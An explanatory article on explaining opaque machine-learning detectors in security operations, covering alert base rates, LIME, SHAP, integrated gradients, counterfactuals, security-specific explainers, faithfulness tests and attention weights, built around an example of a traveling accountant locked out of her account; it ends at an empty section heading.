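# Explaining deep networks, ensembles and attention models in security response, and whether opaque decisions are acceptable

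## What does an automated security system decide, and when is its decision opaque?

Automated security systems monitor activity on an organization's computers and networks and flag what looks like an attack. In a growing number of cases, they also lock an account, cut a machine off the network or block a payment without waiting for a person. Organizations use them because there are too many raw records for people to read. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports of large companies that collect tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. The systems' output goes to a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks.

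Many of the detectors are machine-learning models, programs that learn from past examples which patterns go with attacks. Some are opaque, meaning that even a competent person with full access to the model cannot follow how it gets from input to decision. This is a nuisance when the model only adds an item to a queue, but it is more serious when the model locks an account and its owner asks why.

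### One login, from event to appeal

Suppose an accountant on a business trip signs in at two in the morning, from a hotel abroad, on a laptop that her employer issued last week. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, and its first example is login attempts. The accountant's sign-in is therefore an event, even if nothing is wrong with it. Because there are so many suspicious events, the guidance recommends using software to filter them down to a number people can look at.

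The filter may be a fixed rule or a model. A model takes in the login as a row of numbers (the hour, the distance from the last login, the age of the device, the number of mistyped passwords) and returns a score, say 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score above a threshold set by the organization or the vendor raises an alert. The threshold and the organization's response to scores above it are ordinary policy that anyone with access can read, but the way the model computes the score may be opaque.

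If the login is a thief's but gets a low score, the organization and the customers whose data it holds bear the loss. A high score for the accountant's own login is a false positive, a harmless event that the system treats as an attack, and the burden falls first on an analyst.

The team then triages the alerts, separating those that need action from those it can close. Ndichu and colleagues describe a first tier of analysts who do this sorting, a second who investigate the alerts passed up to them, and a third who do forensics and hunt for threats. A first-tier analyst who finds the accountant's travel booking closes the alert within minutes. Closing the wrong alert can do great harm. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target. A newly bought detector flagged the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the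 alert on to Minneapolis, where staff did not act on it. The detector could have deleted the file automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Harmless alerts also hurt analysts, since some SOCs judge them by how many tickets they close.

If the analyst finds no booking, or if the company lets the software act alone, the accountant loses her access. This is containment, meaning action that limits a suspected attack. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some of it, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised machine to an isolated network, while also letting staff choose actions by hand. Mistakes before this point burden the security team, but a mistaken containment stops the accountant from working, though she had no part in the decision. Similarly, a mistake in fraud control harms the customer whose card the shop declines.

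Her options are less settled. The NIST guidance covers detection, response and recovery in some detail, including how long a containment measure should last. It has no step for the affected person to object, so in practice she calls the help desk.

Many people were in her position one weekend in April 2025, when Microsoft's Entra ID, a service that organizations use to manage sign-ins, flagged passwords as leaked and locked their owners out. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that the passwords were unique and that Microsoft gave users differing explanations. Even people who sign in without a password lost access, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*. One affected user, writing in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025),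 found the account on a list of risky users with "leaked credentials" as the reason. The user thought the warning was false but recommended a password change anyway as the easiest way back in, which restores access without correcting the finding. Microsoft traced the trouble to its own handling of login tokens, so the cause was a logging mistake rather than a model's misjudgment, but the people locked out could hardly have known that.

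### What a system can do to someone

Responses differ a good deal in how much they hurt and in how easily someone can take them back.

| Response | Effect if the person is innocent | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated password prompt, or a code on the phone | A delay of seconds | Nothing, once the person passes the check |
| Forced password change | A few minutes' interruption | The person completes it alone |
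| Quarantined file | A missing document or program | An administrator restores it |
| Blocked payment | A lost purchase or an unpaid bill | The bank releases the payment, perhaps too late |
| Isolated machine | No work on that machine | An analyst checks and reconnects it |
| Disabled account | No mail, files or tools | An administrator restores access; missed work stays missed |
| Report to management or human resources | Suspicion of misconduct | A retraction, which may not restore trust |

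The last row differs in kind from the others because it involves a person's reputation, which nobody can restore with a click the way an administrator can re-enable an account. Nelson and colleagues advise notifying human resources when malicious activity by an insider "has occurred", which presumes that somebody has already established the fact, and a score of 0.93 does not establish it.

### Deep networks, ensembles and attention models

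A deep network passes its input through a stack of layers, each containing many small units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up, and sends on the sum after a simple adjustment (often replacing negative sums with zero). A large network has millions of these weights, or parameters. An engineer can print every weight, but a single weight means almost nothing alone because its effect depends on what earlier units send and what later units do with the result.

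An ensemble combines the outputs of many smaller models, often decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the device less than ten days old?" In a random forest, each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, and the trees vote. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and the program adds up their outputs. One small tree is easy to read, but an ensemble can contain hundreds. If 310 of 500 trees classify the accountant's login as an attack, tracing the path through each of those 310 gives a reader 310 partial reasons, many overlapping and some conflicting, but no single explanation of the ensemble's decision.

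An attention model works on a sequence, such as the last fifty actions in the accountant's session. For each action, it computes what share of information to take from every action in the sequence, including itself. These shares, called attention weights, add up to 1. If the model gives the login a weight of 0.7 on itself, 0.2 on a password reset and 0.1 on a file download, its new description of the login combines information from all three. The next layer does the same with the new descriptions. After a few layers, the description at the login's position contains some information from the whole session, so it is hard to say what a weight on that position refers to. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, stack many such layers.

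In *SoK*, a survey of explanation methods in computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) class deep networks, transformers and ensembles as black boxes, and linear models and decision trees as readable. But even a decision tree can be opaque if its features aren't named. They also found studies that replaced feature names with integers, and a reader can't tell what a tree is testing when its rule is "feature 17 exceeds 0.4".

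### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons people call a system a black box: its owner keeps the workings secret, the person examining it lacks the training to understand it, or the model is too complex for human reasoning to follow at the scale on which it operates.

Secrecy is probably the first source of opacity most SOC analysts encounter. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that an alert often comes with a one-sentence description and "you don't know what logic they put inside", because the logic is proprietary. Only two of the 20 practitioners in their survey used machine-learning tools, so the black boxes their interviewees complained about were probably mostly hand-written detection rules, which an analyst could have read if the vendor had published them. Vendors have a legitimate reason to keep the rules secret,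 since attackers would read them too.

Lack of expertise also has a remedy. The accountant cannot interpret a log entry about her own login, but an analyst can explain it to her.

The third problem, complexity, remains even when a team of specialists has the vendor's code, weights and training data, so neither disclosure nor staff training solves it. Models with this problem are the ones that are opaque in the strict sense. A company that promises "transparency" by opening its files removes secrecy, which may matter a lot to a customer, but a 500-tree ensemble remains just as hard to follow.

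### Why most alerts are false

A detector's recall is the share of real attacks that raise an alert, and its precision is the share of its alerts that are real attacks. Even a sophisticated detector can have high recall and low precision when attacks are rare, because false alarms from harmless activity can outnumber the real detections.

Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 events, of which 100 belong to attacks. Its recall is 99%, so it catches 99 of the 100 attack events. Its false-positive rate is 1%, so it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. Of the 10,098 alerts in total, 99 are real. The precision is therefore 99 / 10,098, or 0.98%, which is the chance that an analyst who opens an alert at random will find an attack.

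Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, brought this argument into the field. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the detector and to forget the base rate, how common attacks are to begin with. Bayes' theorem puts the two together:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

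When attacks are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. In the example above, perfect recall would add only one true alert, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 9%, and cutting it to 0.01% would raise precision to about 50%. Axelsson assumed a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion touching ten records. He calculated that even with perfect recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. He doubted that detectors could reach that rate while still catching at least half of the intrusions.

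He acknowledged that his inputs were guesses. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, report measurements from 115 million network alerts at the SOC of a US supercomputing center between 2018 and 2022. The center's nine-person team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of the alerts were linked to a successful attack. The center's research network was unusually open, so the exact figure will not apply to a bank.

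At least 27% of the alerts came from real attacks that failed, and 49% were benign triggers, events that correctly match a detection rule but have a legitimate explanation. So the tools were not wrong 99.99% of the time. The accountant's login would be a benign trigger, since it was unusual but legitimate. (The "99%" in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one analyst's estimate, and most of it consists of benign triggers too.) Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period were impossible to detect from the network alerts, and a team that raises its thresholds to reduce alerts risks missing more.

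Explanations matter in practice because there are so many alerts to check. At three minutes each, the 10,098 alerts in the example would take about 505 hours. An analyst who gets only a score, without a reason, doesn't know where to start. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer that sells a piece of furniture listed as a "drop table". Attackers use the same words as a database command, so every sale set off an alarm. An analyst who can see which words matched will dismiss that alarm in seconds, but one who sees only "database attack, high severity" has to search through the traffic. If the system acts on alerts without human review, the 9,999 false ones become lockouts and refused payments, and the people affected may want a reason.

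### Where a reason can come from

One way to get a reason is to use an interpretable model, whose reasoning a person can read directly. A short decision tree is the standard example, because the path that the accountant's login took through its questions is the explanation. The other way is to keep the opaque model and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has decided. Some methods score each input feature by its contribution to the decision (feature attribution). Others fit a simple model that imitates the opaque one, so that a person can read the imitation instead (a surrogate). An explanation may be local, covering the one login, or global, covering the model's overall behavior. A readable tree supplies both. Nadeem and colleagues complain that some security papers call their systems interpretable when they have only attached a post hoc method to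 a black box.

The difference matters because a post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. A faithful explanation reports what the model relied on, while a plausible one sounds right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023), a second survey that also runs its own tests, draws nearly the same distinction between fidelity to the model's prediction and coherence with what experts know. In a port scan, an attacker tries many connection points on a machine to see which ones respond. An expert would find an explanation plausible if it mentioned many short connections and few successful logins, but the expert's approval can't establish whether the model used those features.

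For the accountant, a plausible explanation might be "unusual country, unusual hour", which the analyst accepts, leaving the account locked. But suppose the model had reacted only to the new laptop, because most new devices in its training data belonged to attackers. The travel booking would then be irrelevant, and every colleague who got a new laptop that month would risk being locked out too. A faithful explanation would have mentioned the device, but the analyst might well have found that odd and trusted it less.

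## How are the decisions of deep networks and ensembles explained after the fact?

Nobody can tell by looking inside an opaque model whether it locked the accountant out because of the country or the laptop. Most post hoc methods investigate this by changing parts of the login, running the model again and recording how the score changes. Others trace the calculation backward through the network. The usual result is a feature attribution, such as "country 0.45, device 0.35", but two methods can give quite different numbers for the same login. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation.

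### LIME: a straight line near one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave almost like a simple weighted sum close to one particular input. LIME fits that sum and presents its weights as the explanation. It only needs to be able to run the model, so it works on a 500-tree ensemble as well as on a deep network. For the accountant's login it would go like this:

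1. Rewrite the login as yes-or-no statements that a person can read, such as "unusual country", "new device" and "odd hour".
2. Create several thousand variants by switching off randomly chosen statements.
3. Run the model on each variant and record the score.
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the real login. The usual weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real login and σ sets how wide the neighborhood is.
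5. Fit a linear formula to the weighted scores, using at most K statements, and read off its coefficients.

LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L is the squared error between g and the opaque model f, with π giving more weight to samples closer to the input being explained. Ω penalizes the complexity of g.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanations pointed to words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", a problem that the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

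LIME's weakness is that it relies on a linear formula, and no linear formula is faithful to a model whose score bends sharply near the login. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how well the formula fits the variants and showing the user that figure too. Someone also has to choose σ, which sets the neighborhood, and a different choice can produce a different explanation. Explanations can also vary by chance, because two runs generate different variants. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that users shouldn't overlook the uncertainty in its fitting, and later measurements on security data support the warning.

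LIME's formula is a local surrogate. A surrogate can also be global, like the single decision tree that the tool Trustee fits to a whole model.

### Shapley values: dividing the score among the features

Shapley values come from 1950s game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses them to divide a model's score among its features. This method, SHAP, is now one of the most widely used in the field.

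Suppose a simplified detector looks only at country and device. A login scores 0.10 at baseline, 0.30 if only the country is unusual, 0.20 if only the device is new, and 0.90 if both are true, as they are for the accountant. The method divides the 0.80 points above the baseline between the two features. The amount each feature adds depends on which is added first, so the method averages over both orders.

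| Order | Added by country | Added by device |
|---|---|---|
| Country first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Device first | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

With M features, the attribution of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

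Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a model's score as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the score, a missing feature contributes zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to give that feature a larger effect.

Shapley attributions can still mislead because they can hide interactions between features. In this detector, an unusual country alone adds 0.20 to the score and a new device alone adds 0.10, so the other 0.50 of the 0.80 increase comes from the combination. The Shapley calculation splits that 0.50 equally, which gives the country 0.45 (0.20 + 0.25) and the device 0.35 (0.10 + 0.25). A detector that simply adds 0.45 for an unusual country and 0.35 for a new device would give the accountant's login the same score of 0.90 and the same attributions. But if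 alerts start at 0.50, this additive detector flags everyone who logs in from an unusual country on their usual laptop (0.55), while the original detector scores them 0.30 and doesn't flag them. An analyst who sees only the attributions can't tell which detector is running.

Calculating v(S) is also a problem because most models can't run with the country left blank, so someone has to decide what "unknown" means. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average score given the known features. That average is hard to compute, so a common shortcut is to assume that the features are independent and fill the gaps with values from other logins. This can produce impossible logins, such as one from Canada that is 300 kilometers from the previous one in Portugal, and the model's scores for them then count toward the explanation. Sarpong and Commey point out that the definition and the shortcut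 give the same result only if the features are independent. The uniqueness proof therefore determines how to divide the score only after someone has chosen what a missing feature means.

The amount of computation is a more practical obstacle. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, so 39 features, a typical number for network data, give about 550 billion. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear formula, much as LIME does. Its weights come from Shapley theory instead of a user's choice of σ. Like LIME, it gives somewhat different answers on different runs.

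### An exact algorithm for tree ensembles

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) removed the need for sampling when explaining tree ensembles. It was partly a response to the importance scores that standard software already reported, such as how often the trees split on a feature. These scores could fall when a model came to rely on the feature more.

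To find a tree's average output when only the device is known, the algorithm follows the accountant's branch at a split on the device. At a split on the country, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training logins that took it. Repeating this for every set of features takes time proportional to T × L × 2^M, for T trees with up to L leaves each and M features. Tree SHAP instead goes through each tree once and tracks, at every branch, the proportion of sets of each size that would have reached it. It tracks each size separately because the Shapley formula weights sets by size. This reduces the time to T × L × D², where D is the depth of the trees. If an ensemble's score is the sum of its trees' outputs, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the individual trees. Explaining an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, took 0.08 seconds.

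So the 500-tree ensemble that nobody could follow gets an exact attribution almost instantly, and the same login always gets the same numbers. The attribution is exact only in the sense that it follows the Shapley formula with this way of averaging over unknown features.

Lundberg and colleagues also propose SHAP interaction values, which show the hidden interaction by reporting the effect of each pair of features separately. For the simplified detector, these values would be 0.20 for the country, 0.10 for the device and 0.50 for the combination. Calculating them takes about M times as long, and the analyst gets a table of pairs instead of a short list.

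They also defend the equal split as natural. They showed 34 people a small tree in which fever and cough together raise the risk of a disease from 20 to 80, and the most common response was to divide the 60 points equally. But those people could see from the tree that it takes both symptoms to raise the risk, which an analyst with only the two numbers doesn't know.

### Integrated gradients: adding up the slope

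A network's gradient measures how quickly the score changes when a feature changes slightly. It takes little computation, and a saliency map does little more than display it. But the gradient can be zero for a feature that matters a lot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though that input accounts for the whole score.

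Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input called the baseline, moves in a straight line to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

Here x is the real input, x′ the baseline and F the network. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from baseline to input and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, the correct value. The attributions always add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the method takes 20 to 300 runs of the gradient calculation.

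The developer has to choose the baseline. A black image is a fairly natural choice for a picture, but it's less clear what a neutral login is. If the developer sets every feature to zero, the baseline login happens at midnight, in the same place as the last one, on a device that is zero days old. The accountant's week-old laptop is then older than the baseline device, and its age could even appear as evidence in her favor.

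Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree even when neither is in error. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because that input determines the output, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective", which seems right. They also argued from a set of axioms that integrated gradients was the only suitable method of its kind. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and prove corrected versions under different axioms.

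Gradient methods need access to the inside of the network, which a vendor may refuse. They also don't work on ordinary decision trees, because a tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose explaining a decision by telling people what would have changed it. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. A counterfactual explanation states that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned p′ if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. A program searches for alternative values that are as close as possible to the real ones. This requires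 running the model but not understanding its internal logic.

Alerts start at a score of 0.50. The simplified detector gives two counterfactuals for the accountant: she would have scored 0.30 on her old laptop, and 0.20 from her usual country. Either change alone would have prevented the alert, which the Shapley values did not show. In the additive detector, she would still have scored 0.55 on her old laptop, so only the change of country would have prevented the alert.

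Counterfactuals are also easy to check, because anyone with access to the model can enter the changed login and look at the score. Their weakness is that one decision usually has many of them, and which is "closest" depends on how the program measures the distance between, say, two countries, or between three mistyped passwords and one. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open and recommend giving several counterfactuals, with attention to what the person can change. They also list the risk that people will game the systems among the reasons organizations give for keeping them secret. This objection is strong in security, because a thief who learns that a familiar device would have prevented the alert knows to fake one next time.

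### LEMNA and xNIDS: methods made for security data

LIME and SHAP were general tools, and security researchers soon complained that they ignored the structure of files and network traffic. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, built an explainer for deep networks that analyze program code. Unlike LIME, it fits a mixture of several linear formulas, so it can follow a score that changes nonlinearly near the input, and it limits the total difference between the weights of neighboring features. This second technique, known as fused lasso, assumes that neighboring bytes in a program tend to matter together. Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on a malware classifier and on a network that finds where functions begin in compiled code, and reported much higher fidelity than existing methods. Bhusal and colleagues note later findings that LEMNA may do worse than LIME and SHAP in security applications.

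The assumption about neighboring features does not hold for network traffic. Wei, Li and colleagues point out in *XNIDS* (2023) that the fields for TCP and UDP, two ways of sending data, are adjacent in the input although a packet uses only one of them. Intrusion detectors also use earlier packets to assess the current one, but LIME, SHAP and LEMNA vary only the current input.

xNIDS first works out how much history matters. It runs the detector with a limited number of earlier inputs and compares the score with the original one. If the score has moved too far, it doubles the number of inputs, and if the score is close enough, it halves the number and tries again. Next it removes inputs host by host and protocol by protocol, as long as the score holds. It then creates variants around the remaining inputs, giving more weight to recent ones, and fits a formula that selects whole groups of related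 fields before it selects fields within a group.

xNIDS explains a detector's decision and then turns the important features into firewall rules. A rule that is too narrow misses part of the attack, and one that is too broad blocks innocent traffic. Wei and colleagues tested the system on four detectors and report better fidelity and stability than earlier methods. Their design also makes an unfaithful explanation more harmful, since it could lead the firewall to block the wrong machine as well as misinform an analyst.

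### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

If an explanation names the features the model used, changing those features should change the prediction, and changing the others shouldn't. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) compares explanation methods using three tests based on this idea.

- Keep the named features and randomize the rest. The prediction should stay the same.
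- Transplant the named features into an example from another class, for instance from a malicious file into a harmless one. The prediction should follow them.
- Randomize the named features and leave the rest alone. The prediction should change.

In the earlier case, the explanation gave the country and the hour as the reasons, but the model's decision depended only on the laptop. When the first test randomizes the device, many of the variants will drop below the threshold, so the explanation fails even if it looked sensible to the analyst.

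Shreekumar and colleagues ran the tests on five datasets, covering malicious PDF files, phishing websites, malware programs and two kinds of network attack. Occlusion, which replaces features and records the change in the score, did best when the test randomized the named features. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps consistently did worse than XSEC, a network that produces its own explanations. Shreekumar and colleagues designed XSEC, so they had an interest in the outcome. But in other studies, including Bhusal and colleagues' tests on security tasks, LIME and SHAP also did worse than methods that work backward through the network. *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on alerts from a university SOC in Estonia. The best was DeepLIFT, which traces the difference from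 a reference input back through the layers. Together, these results make a fairly good case against using LIME or SHAP by default for deep networks. The case doesn't apply to tree ensembles, where Tree SHAP is available and gradients are not.

The tests are also flawed, because randomizing features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a PDF file with no pages and forty images. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that a score may then drop because the input is strange, not because the feature mattered. They turned to axioms because they could find no empirical test that separated a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or an unnatural input. Testing still seems worthwhile, since an explanation that fails all three tests is hard to defend, but small differences between methods shouldn't count for much.

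Explanations can also be checked against expert judgment. Kalakoti and colleagues asked the SOC's analysts to name the five features that matter most for judging an alert, and found strong agreement with the features that the explanations ranked highly. This tests whether the explanations are plausible to analysts, not whether they are faithful to the model. Three of the five features are outputs of a clustering program (two similarity scores and an outlier label), so an explanation that cites them leaves out how that program produced them. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents a framework that aims to match explanations to analysts' knowledge, and success at this would also need separate evidence of faithfulness.

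### Running the same explanation twice

Shreekumar and colleagues also ran each method twice on the same inputs with different random seeds and measured the overlap between the two runs' top ten features, where 1 means the same ten features. They timed how long each method took on a laptop to explain a whole test set, which was about 2,000 files for PDF malware and 4,000 connections for network intrusion.

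| Method | Overlap, PDF malware | Overlap, network intrusion | Seconds, PDF malware | Seconds, network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.116 | 0.419 | 194 | 40 |
| SHAP | 0.170 | 0.532 | 402 | 294 |
| LEMNA | 0.381 | 0.740 | 2,297 | 1,061 |
| Occlusion | 1.0 | 1.0 | 75 | 42 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11 | 28 |
| Saliency maps | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

An overlap of 0.116 means that two LIME explanations of the same PDF file shared about one feature in ten. That is only slightly more than chance, since the files have 135 features and two random lists of ten would overlap by 0.074 on average. The network data has only 39 features, so random lists would overlap by 0.256, which makes LIME's 0.419 less reassuring than it looks. More samples would reduce the noise but take more time.

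The differences in speed matter little when analysts will read the alerts, because even the slowest method takes far less time than the reading. LIME needed about a tenth of a second per PDF file. xNIDS, the slowest method, took 7,200 seconds on the network data, or 1.8 seconds per connection. At that rate, explaining the 10,098 alerts in the earlier base-rate example would take about five hours, against roughly 70 seconds for integrated gradients. Analysts would need 505 hours to read the same alerts. Five hours is still too long if the system must explain each alert before it acts on a burst of them.

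An explanation can be perfectly stable without being faithful. A program that named the same ten features for every file would also score 1.0. Saliency maps were perfectly stable and the fastest method on four of the five datasets, yet they trailed in the fidelity tests. Low stability is more informative, because two lists that share only one feature can't both be the model's ten most important features. Explanations can also be manipulated so that the named features change while the prediction hardly does.

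### Can exact Shapley values rank the wrong feature first?

Sampling noise can be fixed in principle, but a more basic criticism applies to Shapley values even when they are computed exactly. *Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) starts from a logical definition of importance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Otherwise it is irrelevant and plays no part in guaranteeing the prediction.

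The additive detector already shows the conflict. Its score for an unusual country is high enough to trigger an alert whether the device is old (0.55) or new (0.90). The device is therefore irrelevant to the alert, but its Shapley value is 0.35.

Marques-Silva and Huang give a worse example of their own, a small decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. It always predicts 1 for honors students. For other students, it predicts 7 for those from urban homes who study arts, 4 for those from non-urban homes who study arts, and 0 for the rest. For an honors student from an urban home who studies science, only her honors status matters for the prediction of 1. But working through the formula gives her honors status a Shapley value of exactly 0, her urban home about 0.08 and her field of study −0.50.

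Honors status gets a zero because its effects cancel out over all the orderings. The average prediction over all possible students is 1.42, so learning first that she is an honors student lowers the expected number to 1. If her field is already known, the expected number is 0.5, and learning that she is an honors student raises it to 1. If the tree's predictions for arts students change from 7 and 4 to 3 and 2, honors status ranks first, at 0.28, even though the predictions for honors students stay the same.

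These problems extend beyond one unusual tree. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no variables, except the two constant ones, and found at least one of the problems on their list in more than 99% of them. None showed the extreme case, in which every relevant feature gets a score of zero and every irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to smoother models and proves that an irrelevant feature can receive the largest score.

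The obvious reply is that relevance and attribution measure different things. Shapley values account for the difference between the average score and the score in a given case, and no one claimed that they identify what guarantees a decision. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that asking which attribution method is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) responds to this defence by arguing that a measure of importance has failed if it gives zero to a decisive feature and its top score to one that can neither secure the prediction nor help to change it.

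Both sides have a point, depending on the question. Even in the additive detector, 0.35 for the device is a reasonable answer for an analyst who wants to know why this login scored higher than most. But the same number is misleading if the accountant asks whether her new laptop got her locked out, because she would have been locked out anyway.

In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the critics narrow their complaint to the choice of v(S), the rule for what the model outputs when only some features are known, and keep Shapley's way of averaging. They replace v(S) with a rule based on whether the known features are sufficient for the prediction. If the new v(S) is 1 when they are sufficient and 0 otherwise, the student's honors status gets a score of 1 and her other features get 0. In the additive detector, the country gets 1 and the device gets 0. In the original detector, each gets 0.5 because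 the alert requires both. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) formally requires that a feature's corrected score be zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

Marques-Silva and Huang concede that this repair is computationally demanding. To establish that some features are sufficient, a program has to show that no combination of values for the other features would change the prediction. The check also covers combinations that never occur in practice, so a feature can count as relevant because of a single impossible login that would not trigger the alert.

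## Do attention weights or written reasons show what a model relied on?

LIME, SHAP and similar methods add an explanation to a model that doesn't supply one. Attention models seem to need these methods less, because they compute weights that look like a record of what mattered. Language models can also write a reason in plain English. If analysts could take either the weights or the written reasons at face value, they would avoid most of the problems with post hoc explanations.

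Suppose the detector that locked out the accountant processes her session as a sequence of actions, and its interface colors each action by its attention weight. The login from the new laptop is bright red, which means it has a high weight. That doesn't establish that the laptop caused the alert, although for several years many researchers drew this kind of conclusion from such pictures.

### How attention combines information

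For each action in the session, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful at that position, the key describes what kind of information the action has, and the value is the information that the layer passes on. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula:

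Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of the whole sequence, and d is the length of a key. The layer multiplies a query by every key, which gives one number per action, and divides by √d to keep the numbers moderate. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values.

Say the detector compares two actions, the login and a later password reset, and their scaled scores are 2.2 and 0. Softmax raises e to each score, which gives 9.03 and 1, and divides by the total. The weights are therefore 0.9 for the login and 0.1 for the reset. Now suppose both actions have the same value vector, (3, 1):

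0.9 × (3, 1) + 0.1 × (3, 1) = (3, 1)

0.1 × (3, 1) + 0.9 × (3, 1) = (3, 1)

Swapping the weights doesn't change what the rest of the network receives, so the verdict stays the same, but the interface would now color the reset red instead of the login. If the reset's value were (0, 2), swapping the weights would change the output substantially, from (2.7, 1.1) to (0.3, 1.9). An analyst who sees only the weights can't tell which case applies.

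Two different actions seldom have identical value vectors, but nearly equal ones are more common than one might expect because earlier layers mix information from the whole session into every position. The attention weights also have to add up to 1, so some actions receive weight even when nothing in the session is relevant.

A transformer runs many of these calculations side by side. Each one is an attention head, with its own queries, keys and values. BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often use for such experiments, has 144 heads. It therefore produces 144 sets of weights to color in, and different sets can give the most weight to different words.

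### The dispute over attention as explanation

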